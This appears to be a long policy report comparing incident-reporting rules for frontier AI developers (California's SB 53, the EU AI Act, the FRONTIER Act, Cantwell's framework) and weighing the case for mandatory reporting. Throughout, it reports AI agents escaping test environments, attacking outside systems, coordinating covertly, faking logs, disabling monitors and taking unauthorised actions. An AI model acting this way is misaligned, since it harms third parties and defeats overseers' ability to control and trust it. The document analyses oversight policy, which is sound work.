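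If a warehouse worker had cut a hand while clearing out the spoiled food, the developer would arguably have had to report by 24 March, but another $700 million of damage would have made no difference. If the model had falsified its logs, the state could cite the $200 million of damage as evidence that the deception showed a greater catastrophic risk, though the developer could dispute this.

**Under the AI Act,** the model is presumed to have systemic risk because its training used far more than 10^25 operations. But the developer never released it, and unlike in the Hugging Face case, no released model was involved. The developer would cite the exemption for testing and say that its duties had not begun. The AI Office would answer that deleting a real company's records is not a laboratory experiment, or that internal use had already put the model on the market.

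If the Act applies, the harm is serious enough to report. Under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, as summarised by Taylor Wessing (2025), the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage both matter. The spoiled food is permanently lost and is property on any definition, so the AI Office would not need to argue that data counts as property. A developer that had signed the Code of Practice would have until 24 March to report serious harm to property, or until 14 March if the AI Office treated the episode as a serious cybersecurity breach.

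**Under Cantwell's framework,** the developer would have to decide whether the episode was a "serious failure" or a "safety incident", because no minimum amount of damage is known. In the ordinary sense of the words, it was surely both. The model escaped from its test environment, which is on the framework's list of dangers, and did expensive damage to a company uninvolved in the test. The best argument against reporting is that the framework is about catastrophic harm and $200 million in damage is not a catastrophe. If a bill borrowed SB 53's $1 billion figure, that argument would probably succeed unless the bill also covered escapes regardless of the damage they caused. As far as is known, the framework also sets no deadline for reporting.

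If the logistics company had kept good backups, restored its records within an hour and lost almost nothing, the model would have behaved the same way. California would still not require a report, and there would no longer be the serious harm needed to trigger reporting under the AI Act. Only a rule that covered the escape itself, as Cantwell's might, would require a report in both cases.

### The incidents and the three rules compared

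In the table, "official" marks a statement by a public authority, and "reading" marks an interpretation of the rule's wording that no authority has confirmed. The column on Cantwell's framework contains only readings, because the framework has no legal force.

| Event | SB 53 | AI Act, Article 55 | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Not reportable (official) | OpenAI notified the AI Office. Probably reportable, because one model was already released (reading) | Very probably reportable (reading) |
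| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Not reportable (reading) | The Commission reportedly confirmed a report, but Euractiv disputes this. Probably no duty, for lack of serious harm (reading) | Probably reportable as a loss of control (reading) |
| OpenAI's agents use or attack RubyGems | Not reportable on the known facts (reading) | No formal report received (official). Probably no duty without proven harm (reading) | Depends on whether the agents tried to exploit the flaw (reading) |
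| Anthropic's model submits 20 visa applications | Not reportable (reading) | Not reportable, for lack of a listed harm (reading) | Doubtful, depending on the meaning of "serious" (reading) |
| Google's disclosure about three companies' systems | Reportable only with an injury, deception of the developer or more than $1 billion in damage (reading) | Depends on the harm and on whether the model was released (reading) | Reportable if a bill covers unauthorised access (reading) |
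| Invented case: $200 million in damage, no injuries | Not reportable unless the model deceived its developer (reading) | Reportable if the Act covers a model in testing (reading) | Probably reportable, unless a bill sets a higher damage threshold (reading) |

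## Who in Washington would receive the reports, and how soon

Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires developers to report incidents like these. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

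A bill based on Cantwell's framework would have to say which office receives developers' reports and set a deadline. The plausible recipients are the White House's Super Intelligence Force, NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. None of them is backed by a law that clearly covers failures of AI models. The Super Intelligence Force has made a request, NIST and CISA have published voluntary practices, and the under secretary is only proposed in the FRONTIER Act, the House bill compared with SB 53 in earlier sections.

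### The White House's request

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force in late September 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

After Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications in October, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. No law backs this demand. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a statement in which the task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

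Developers still have reasons to comply. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary and one of the task force's vice-chairs, has vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. That threat would matter to a company that sells its models abroad, but the company has no statute to consult on what counts as an incident or what happens if it reports one late.

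Michael is also designing the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

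By November the task force had changed its approach. At a meeting on 12 November, its officials told federal agencies that their usual standards for acting against companies over cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. They urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. This account comes from an unnamed official cited in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Leniency may well produce more candid reports than threats do, but federal agencies can promise it only for themselves, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days after the meeting.

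The task force has since agreed with AI companies on deadlines for four goals of the nonbinding accord that leading developers signed in September. One goal is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The task force could act quickly on reports. Its chair oversees the intelligence agencies, which would help if a foreign government had stolen a model's weights. However, a later president could quickly abolish the task force, and it isn't required to keep incident records that other agencies or researchers could learn from. If Michael's reporting system works, a bill could keep it and place it in a permanent institution.

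### NIST and the October practices

NIST is the obvious recipient under Cantwell's framework because it would write the standards that developers had to meet. If several companies reported that agents had escaped through the same kind of weakness, NIST could revise the standard, and its AI centre could test whether the revision worked. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

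NIST does not enforce its standards. It cannot fine a developer for reporting late or order the developer to stop a test. Congress could give NIST some investigative powers without making it a regulator. A 2002 law already lets NIST investigate building collapses and subpoena evidence, but not punish anyone, and a similar arrangement might suit AI incidents.

The agency has already drafted much of what a reporting rule needs. On 16 October, it joined CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. Hoefer writes that the practices create channels for sharing incident information with all three agencies. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called them the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on isolating models during tests.

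NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. The definition applies whether or not the actions affect anyone outside the company.

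This definition works well for most of the earlier cases. It covers the visa applications and the hypothetical agent that trained an unauthorised copy of itself and switched off the monitor. It excludes an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because somebody did instruct it. It would probably also exclude the month of unsupervised self-improvement, because those agents were doing what the company had told them to.

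The practices also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a company found an open route from its test network to the internet that no agent had used, that would be a near miss. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up before they attacked Hugging Face would probably count as a control incident itself, because the agents had already coordinated without permission.

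A developer should also verify and strengthen its containment before letting agents resume work. The return of the message board at OpenAI is a good reason to do this.

Cantwell's staff could borrow these definitions, but they would have to define "significant." Under the practices, each company would set its own criteria and severity scores, and a common severity score is left to future work. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists further plans, including updated incident response guidelines and work on how companies share information about incidents.

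NIST's independence is less certain than it was. Officials at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If incident reports went to CAISI, developers might reasonably wonder whether the White House would read them too, and the public might wonder whether a report that embarrassed a favoured company would be properly reviewed. A statute could help by specifying who may see the reports.

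### CISA and the victims of attacks

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. A 2022 law directs it to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The reporting duty falls mainly on victims, so if a developer's agents broke into a power company, the power company would be the one to report it.

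A victim may not know whose agents attacked it. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first. If developers also reported to CISA, it could link one company's missing agents to a recent unexplained intrusion at another. CISA also regularly warns organisations about weaknesses that attackers are using, whereas California's emergency office has no clear way to alert other AI developers.

The agency would be a worse choice for incidents that involve no intrusion. In July, for example, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. No network needed defending, so a cybersecurity agency would have had little to contribute.

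At its November meeting, the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits when they voluntarily share information about threats, was then close to expiring.

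### An under secretary for AI security

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, to receive incident reports. The Under Secretary would also write rules and license the organisations that independently check the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill. Its text is dated 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack.

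The Commerce Department could do more with a report than NIST or CISA could. After a critical safety incident, the under secretary could require a new independent assessment of the developer. This power would cover only "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

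The Secretary could issue such an order only if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines with the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify. The bill also bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Michael could presumably still threaten export controls for other reasons.

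### What the FRONTIER Act would make reportable

The bill lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California law but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them.

| Kind of incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them | Only if it causes death or injury | No harm needed |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm needed | Harm needed |
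| Loss of control of a frontier model | Only if it causes death or injury | No harm needed |
| A model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | No harm needed | No harm needed |

These deletions would change the answer in many of the earlier cases. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, if one of the models had passed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer would have to report a foreign intelligence service's theft of its weights straight away, even if no one had been hurt. In the invented Rotterdam case, the developer learned on 9 March that its model had deleted a company's stock records, so its report would be due on 12 March, whereas California would probably never have received one.

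The broader wording creates its own problems. The bill does not define loss of control, and none of the rules it requires the under secretary to write would clearly cover the term. If all of the more than 80 episodes alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI counted, the company would have had to file more than 80 reports. If "control" meant only the ability to switch a model off, it might have had to file very few. The weights category may also be too wide, because an engineer who opened the files without the right permission would have gained unauthorised access even if they copied nothing.

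A developer could also argue that the definition excludes an unreleased model under test, because the model has not been "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce. The argument is weak, since every report must state whether the incident involved internal use, but Congress could easily rule it out by mentioning testing.

A report would have to give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and any other information the under secretary requires by regulation. Unlike SB 53, the bill would therefore let the under secretary ask for logs or an analysis of the cause without new legislation. Any frontier developer that failed to report could face a civil penalty, including those too small for California's penalty clause.

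The under secretary would have to review developers' reports and restrict them to staff who needed to see them. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive them. From 2028, Congress and the president would get a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The bill expressly exempts the independent assessments, but not the incident reports, from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law. Existing exemptions for confidential business information might protect much of what the incident reports contained, but a cautious company would want an explicit exemption.

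### How soon

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. California allows 15 days from discovery. The bill's wording also makes it harder to postpone the start of the reporting period. In the earlier example, engineers noticed gaps in a model's logs on 3 March and established on 20 March that it had been hiding its actions. The federal deadline would be 23 March at the latest, and earlier if the evidence supported a reasonable belief before 20 March.

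The developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Unlike California's similar rule, this one would clearly cover a model that had escaped and was about to cause its first injury.

The imminent-risk rule has a drafting flaw. The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a developer could argue that a call to the police replaced its report to the under secretary. Congress should require both the call and the report, because otherwise the government's AI specialists might not hear about the most dangerous incidents.

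New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027, also requires reports within 72 hours, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 sets the same deadline, starting at the same time. Both states use California's definition, which Fischer and Presta say no AI breakout has clearly met.

A short deadline means the first report will be incomplete, and the engineers who could fill the gaps are also the ones trying to stop the incident. If the law requires a full explanation at that point, the company will either guess or write so cautiously that the government learns very little.

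The attack on Hugging Face took a weekend. A report 15 days later would be more accurate and could help NIST improve a standard, but it would come too late to help another victim cut off the agents' access or change its passwords. Even a report made within 72 hours could arrive after a two-day attack had ended, although the victims would still have damage to find and repair.

It makes sense to ask for a short notice first and the analysis later, as the EU's Code of Practice does. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach only in part. It would let a developer amend its report "as necessary" but sets no date for a final report, so a company could file three lines within 72 hours and never add to them. The under secretary's power to require additional information might fill this gap, but a deadline in the statute would be safer.

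A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after a developer notices an incident. Anthropic's model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police learned of the incident in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. A 72-hour rule could have shortened the delay by a few days at most. To shorten the rest, a bill would have to require developers to monitor their agents, as the October practices recommend.

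### Duplicate reports and preemption

If an escaped model injured someone in 2027, its developer might have to tell Cal OES within 15 days, New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and the EU's AI Office on a schedule that depended on the harm. A federal law would add another report. Filing it would cost little for a company that spends billions of dollars on training. The greater burden would fall in the first three days, when lawyers would have to compare several definitions and ask busy engineers to check each version of the facts.

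SB 53 offers one way to reduce this duplication. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and it violates California law if it doesn't follow that rule. The FRONTIER Act's reporting clause would be a good candidate, since it requires faster reporting and covers more events. The developer would file one report, and California could still enforce the duty to file it.

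The FRONTIER Act would instead bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding incident reporting, transparency about catastrophic risk, or outside audits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States could argue from the word "new" that laws already in force would survive, but the bill's supporters do not intend that.

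There is a reasonable case for preemption, because AI models are used across state borders and an agency that receives every report can see patterns that several state offices, each with a few reports, would miss. Senator Cruz has said that a federal standard would need to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call. State rules on incident reporting are still fairly consistent, because the three states share a definition. They would become less consistent if California adopted the expanded reporting that Newsom's office recommended in November.

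But the bill would preempt more state reporting rules than it would replace. It would stop states from requiring reports about AI models in general, including reports of any "material failure of a safety mitigation", while the federal duty covers only four kinds of incident and only frontier models. If a smaller model's safeguards failed dangerously, the developer might not have to report it to Washington, and no state could require a report either. California could not expand its rule to cover near misses, even if Congress never added them to the federal rule.

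The bill gives the under secretary up to 180 days to set up the reporting system but does not delay preemption, which would therefore begin when the bill became law. Developers could then go almost six months with neither state reporting rules nor a working federal system.

States would keep general laws that do not target AI developers, including those California used to sue OpenAI. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue under the federal reporting rule. That is a real concession, though under that rule they could enforce only the duties Congress creates.

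The better compromise would be for Congress to preempt state reporting rules only for incidents that developers must report to the federal government, and only once the federal system is running. Developers would avoid most duplicate reports, and states could still experiment with rules for kinds of failure that Congress had left out. Republicans who want a single national rule might find this too little and insist on broader preemption in exchange for their votes.

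### The prospects of a bill

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, including the FRONTIER Act and Cantwell's bill with Todd Young, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Cantwell's framework cannot lapse because it has no legislative text, but her staff would be drafting a bill for a new Congress.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on an AI bill in October without Cantwell's involvement. The majority leader controls the Senate's schedule, so his bill would reach a vote more easily than one from the minority. Cantwell might still influence Thune's bill, because most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and neither party usually has that many.

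Cantwell's letter with Republican Senator Mike Rounds suggests where the parties might agree. They sent it to Clayton and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 13 October, six days after Cantwell published her framework. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the senators said companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped, evaded monitoring or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. The senators asked for a national response built around "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI", and for CAISSI to have enough money and expertise.

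That list of four does not include mandatory incident reporting. The senators clearly saw incidents as evidence of a problem, but in their letter they asked the administration to act and did not propose a law. A Republican who supports federal testing does not necessarily support penalties for companies that fail to report incidents.

The party that controls the Senate in January 2027 will chair the Commerce Committee. Before the November elections, Roll Call noted that a Democratic majority could make Cantwell chair again. She could then hold hearings on her own bill and put it to a committee vote. Under a Republican majority, she would need the chairman's cooperation for both, and Cruz's views on state laws would strongly influence the text.

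Even as chair, Cantwell would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Roll Call contrasts her framework with the voluntary standards and self-regulation that the White House and some congressional Republicans prefer. A reporting duty may be easier to pass than the rest of the framework, because the administration has already told developers to report and is building a system to receive the reports. Congress could put that demand into law without first agreeing on safety standards, if the bill itself defined which incidents developers must report.

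### Recipients, deadlines and publication

| Regime | Status | Recipient | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Cal OES | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, effective at the start of 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual report by the office |
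| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code | No duty to publish reports |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual report to Congress and the president from 2028 |
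| October 2026 practices | Voluntary guidance | NIST, NSA and CISA | No binding deadline | Developers encouraged to share information publicly |
| Super Intelligence Force | Request | Federal officials, through a system that Emil Michael is designing | Immediately | Not settled |
| Cantwell's framework | Principles | Not settled | Not settled | Public disclosure of risks and mitigation; not settled for incident reports |

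## Arguments for and against a duty to report

The case for making developers report their failures rests on four premises:

- developers see failures that outsiders cannot;
- they will not reliably disclose those failures unless the law makes them;
- whoever receives the reports can use them to make AI safer;
- the gain is worth the cost.

The case for a duty to report depends on all four points. A law would achieve little if it only required companies to disclose what they already disclose, or if it produced reports nobody could act on.

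### What only developers can see

When a failure stays inside a laboratory, usually only the developer has evidence of it. If an agent switches off a monitor and an engineer later restores it, the public will learn of the incident only from the company or someone who works there.

Outsiders can see more once a failure reaches their own computers, but, like Hugging Face, they may not know whose agents are responsible. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the company running it, known as agent attribution. This would help victims and make it riskier for developers to stay silent about failures.

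Evidence about products in everyday use is more scattered. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares AI with farm pesticides, which can harm people far from the manufacturer. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most state governments contribute to pesticide reporting. AI companies could collect more evidence from their own customers, but some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and existing forms don't always capture what happened. A duty that falls only on developers suits laboratory failures much better than harm from products in use.

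Developers can also be wrong about their own models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can reward it for misleading testers and incident investigators. They add that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. METR's finding that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs supports their argument. An honest company could file a false report without knowing it, so investigators need access to the underlying records as well as the company's account.

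### Whether companies would disclose failures anyway

Opponents of a new duty can point out that AI companies disclosed a good deal voluntarily in 2026. Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications and reviewed its past runs after OpenAI's disclosure in July. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about incidents before the public knew of them. California law did not require the companies to disclose most of this.

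But the companies chose when to disclose failures and to whom. OpenAI took a month to write to the Australian government about the Medicare portal, and its leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before Reuters published the story. Bastians and Herbosch add that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the AI Office. According to Matias and Zhang, the other developers that looked for similar incidents after July quickly found some that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. These developers apparently looked only because a competitor had been embarrassed.

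Nobody outside the companies can tell how many incidents they have withheld, because the public record includes only those that became public. The allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times suggests that the number withheld could be large.

A company that discloses a failure takes on the bad publicity and legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and to people who might otherwise be harmed. Fear of exposure gives companies some reason to disclose, since a scandal is usually worse for a company that tried to hide it. That fear is weakest for failures inside a laboratory, because outsiders are least likely to discover them, so a reporting law is most needed for those failures.

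The White House and some leading developers have tried a voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a path toward a standard of self-regulation. He considers it in many ways a positive step but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies can adopt such commitments quickly and revise them easily, but a company that has only promised to report incidents can break that promise when reporting would harm it most.

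Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally. The evidence supports Arnold most clearly on the timing of reports. Showing that companies have disclosed too few incidents is harder because nobody has the full count.

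A legal duty would not guarantee disclosure either. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that uncertainty about the scope of the EU rule may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems episode. They want the rule interpreted in line with its purpose, and stronger incentives for voluntary reports. Employees can provide another check if the law protects them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that whistleblower protections are common in frontier AI rules but missing from New York's RAISE Act, which will therefore depend more on the companies' honesty.

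### Whether reports would make AI safer

In a September 2026 brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report covered incidents, that independent experts investigate them or that the industry learns from them. After the Hugging Face attack, limited and voluntary investigations identified specific lessons for building safer systems but left important questions open. The EU's rules do not require developers to share such lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

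Kara's seven recommendations include several measures that SB 53 lacks, such as mandatory reports of near misses, rules on preserving data, independent investigations and plans to fix failures. Someone would also have to check that developers carried out those plans, and share the lessons with other companies. Kara also wants governments to pilot safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

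The message board that OpenAI's agents set up before they attacked Hugging Face is a fair test of this package. Under it, OpenAI would have had to report the board, keep the agents' messages and explain how it would prevent another. Reporting might not have prevented the attack, because the agents rebuilt the board within two days of its removal and few regulators could have read a report and intervened in that time. But it would have given other developers a reason to look for hidden coordination among their own agents, perhaps months before they did.

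*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give the government a more active role. A company would notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency response if needed. The agency could then demand enough information to investigate and order all relevant AI providers to change their security and safety procedures.

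The power to give orders to the whole industry would connect reporting to safety more directly than anything in SB 53. If one company's agents escaped through widely used software, the agency could make every developer fix the same vulnerability. But if the agency misunderstood the cause, it would impose the same mistake on everyone. It would need engineers who could challenge the developers' engineers, and a way to withdraw an order quickly.

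### How nine other industries do it

Wei and Heim classified US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and looked for common practices. Their study is therefore better evidence of how experienced industries organise reporting than of how many accidents each system prevents.

They sort the choices into seven dimensions, and Cantwell's framework has settled only a few of them.

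| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | Apparently both |
| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Developers submit; recipient not settled |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | "Safety incidents", not defined |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Not settled |
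| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Not settled |
| Action after a report | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit, regulatory action | "Consequences", not yet specified |

Wei and Heim distinguish four levels of risk. A gap in a test network's firewall is a hazard, and running an agent on that network creates a situation. If the agent gets out but damages nothing, that is a near miss, and if it deletes somebody's files, it has caused harm. They count near misses and harm as incidents, and classify hazards and situations as issues that come before an incident. A law could reasonably require reports of incidents and leave hazards to audits, because any large computer network has plenty of hazards.

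The goal of a reporting system affects most other choices about its design. A system for learning from failures needs people to volunteer embarrassing details, which a system for accountability would use to punish someone. Wei and Heim found that few systems combine the two goals, and suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

In the nine industries, regulators usually run the mandatory systems. Agencies without regulatory powers tend to run the voluntary ones, which people may trust more because they do not punish anybody. Regulators may also be reluctant to invite reports that make them look bad. NIST could face this problem under Cantwell's framework, even though it has no power to punish developers. If agents kept escaping from companies that had followed NIST's standards, each report would be evidence that the standards were inadequate.

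Independent databases, such as the AI Incident Database, already collect AI cases from the public. Wei and Heim consider them a good first step, but say they lack support from industry and government and often don't have the information needed to learn from the cases. Eight of the nine industries have gone further and set up other reporting systems.

### Why aviation protects people who report

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the pilots' regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA can promise anonymity, and people who report get some protection from liability. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary systems managed by a non-regulator.

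Protecting pilots who report their own mistakes makes sense because many mistakes leave no trace. If a pilot misreads an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude and meets no other aircraft, the authorities may never find out. Punishing the few who confess would mostly teach the others to keep quiet. When pilots can report safely, the authorities can learn that dozens of them have misread the same instruction.

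Cantwell's call for consequences can be compatible with this. Aviation has penalties and compulsory accident reports as well as the confidential system. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory powers. Airlines and manufacturers are more willing to take part in its investigations because they get access to information about the incident. Congress could similarly penalise AI developers for concealing a serious incident while protecting people who reported a near miss.

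The comparison with pilots is weaker when the reporter is a company. An anonymous report is hard to trace among so many pilots, but with about five frontier developers, an expert might quickly identify the company. A company that tests hacking agents behind a weak barrier has also made a business decision, not a slip like a pilot's misreading of an instruction. If a safe harbour covered every reported escape, a company could keep running reckless tests indefinitely as long as it reported each escape on time.

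A narrower safe harbour would avoid most of that danger. It could protect a developer from fines for the reported failure, but not if the failure happened again or the developer had ignored a known weakness. Victims should still be able to sue. GovAI proposes only piloting the idea, which is sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection would change a developer's behaviour.

Employees fit the aviation model better, since the large developers have thousands of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a hybrid in which organisations must report certain incidents and a voluntary channel collects others. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a central, voluntary hub through which the federal government would collect and analyse incident data. Such a hub would be a poor substitute for a duty to report serious incidents, for the reasons given above, but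 it could take an engineer's account of a near miss that the company had decided not to report.

### The objection that the terms are too vague

Most objections concern whether the benefits of a duty to report outweigh its burdens, and one of the most serious is that its terms are vague. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology compared the term "critical safety incident" with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which it said still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. The Institute added that whether anything is enforceable depends on whether such terms are defined precisely.

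The 2022 law was in some ways harder to put into practice. It left much of the definition to a CISA rule that had to suit hospitals, banks, pipelines and water companies, whereas a rule for frontier developers would apply to a handful of companies doing similar work. But cybersecurity specialists had decades of experience with intrusions, while Matias and Zhang point out that there are no standards for AI incidents or for analysing them afterwards. They expect transparency efforts to be unreliable until someone develops them.

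NIST's October practices provide starting definitions of control incidents and near misses. The main lesson of the 2022 law is that Congress should not leave the whole definition to an agency. Congress could list a few events that take little judgment to identify, such as an agent reaching an outside network without permission or model weights leaving secure storage. Developers could report those events as soon as the law took effect, while the agency defined harder cases such as unsafe self-improvement.

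### The objection that there would be too many reports

If an agency received a full report on each of the tens of thousands of incidents in Cantwell and Rounds's letter, it might miss a serious one.

A broad duty to report is manageable only if the agency can choose which reports to investigate. Suppose developers filed 30,000 reports a year. Reading them at an hour each would take about 15 full-time staff, which a federal agency could afford. Spending a week investigating each one would take more than 600.

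Congress could require prompt, separate reports only when an agent had reached someone else's systems, disabled a safeguard or caused harm. For lesser episodes, a company could file a quarterly table with counts and short descriptions. If escapes per thousand test runs doubled after a company changed its training method, the agency could see that from the counts alone and ask why.

Many of the episodes in the senators' count would probably not qualify for a separate report, since the letter also included models that had merely behaved unexpectedly. California's experience so far suggests the opposite danger, that a threshold could be so high that the state receives no reports.

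### The objection about cost and conflicting rules

The Cato Institute responded to Cantwell's framework within two days. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) accepts that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute". Citing experience with other digital technologies, Londono argues that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

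Rules on incidents differ in what companies must report as well as how soon. According to Wei and Heim, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report "illegal content", a category that has little to do with an AI agent escaping from a test. Because this duty comes from Chinese law, an American statute could not remove it.

Londono's argument is a stronger case for a single federal rule than against a duty to report. An agreement among authorities to accept a common form would save companies much of the duplicated work, even if Congress left state laws in place.

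The direct cost of reporting looks small beside the harm these laws are meant to prevent, so even an expensive system may need to prevent only a few disasters to be worthwhile. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on reporting and the agency spent another $50 million, the total would be $100 million a year, and preventing one $1 billion disaster every ten years would cover it. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can yet estimate how many disasters reporting would prevent.

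People who want more safety testing worry that a duty to report could discourage it. If the duty begins when a company discovers a failure, the companies that look hardest for failures will have the most to report. A developer could reduce its exposure by testing less or monitoring its agents less closely. Matias and Zhang say the RAISE Act already gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. A duty to monitor agents would also stop companies from avoiding reports by not looking for failures.

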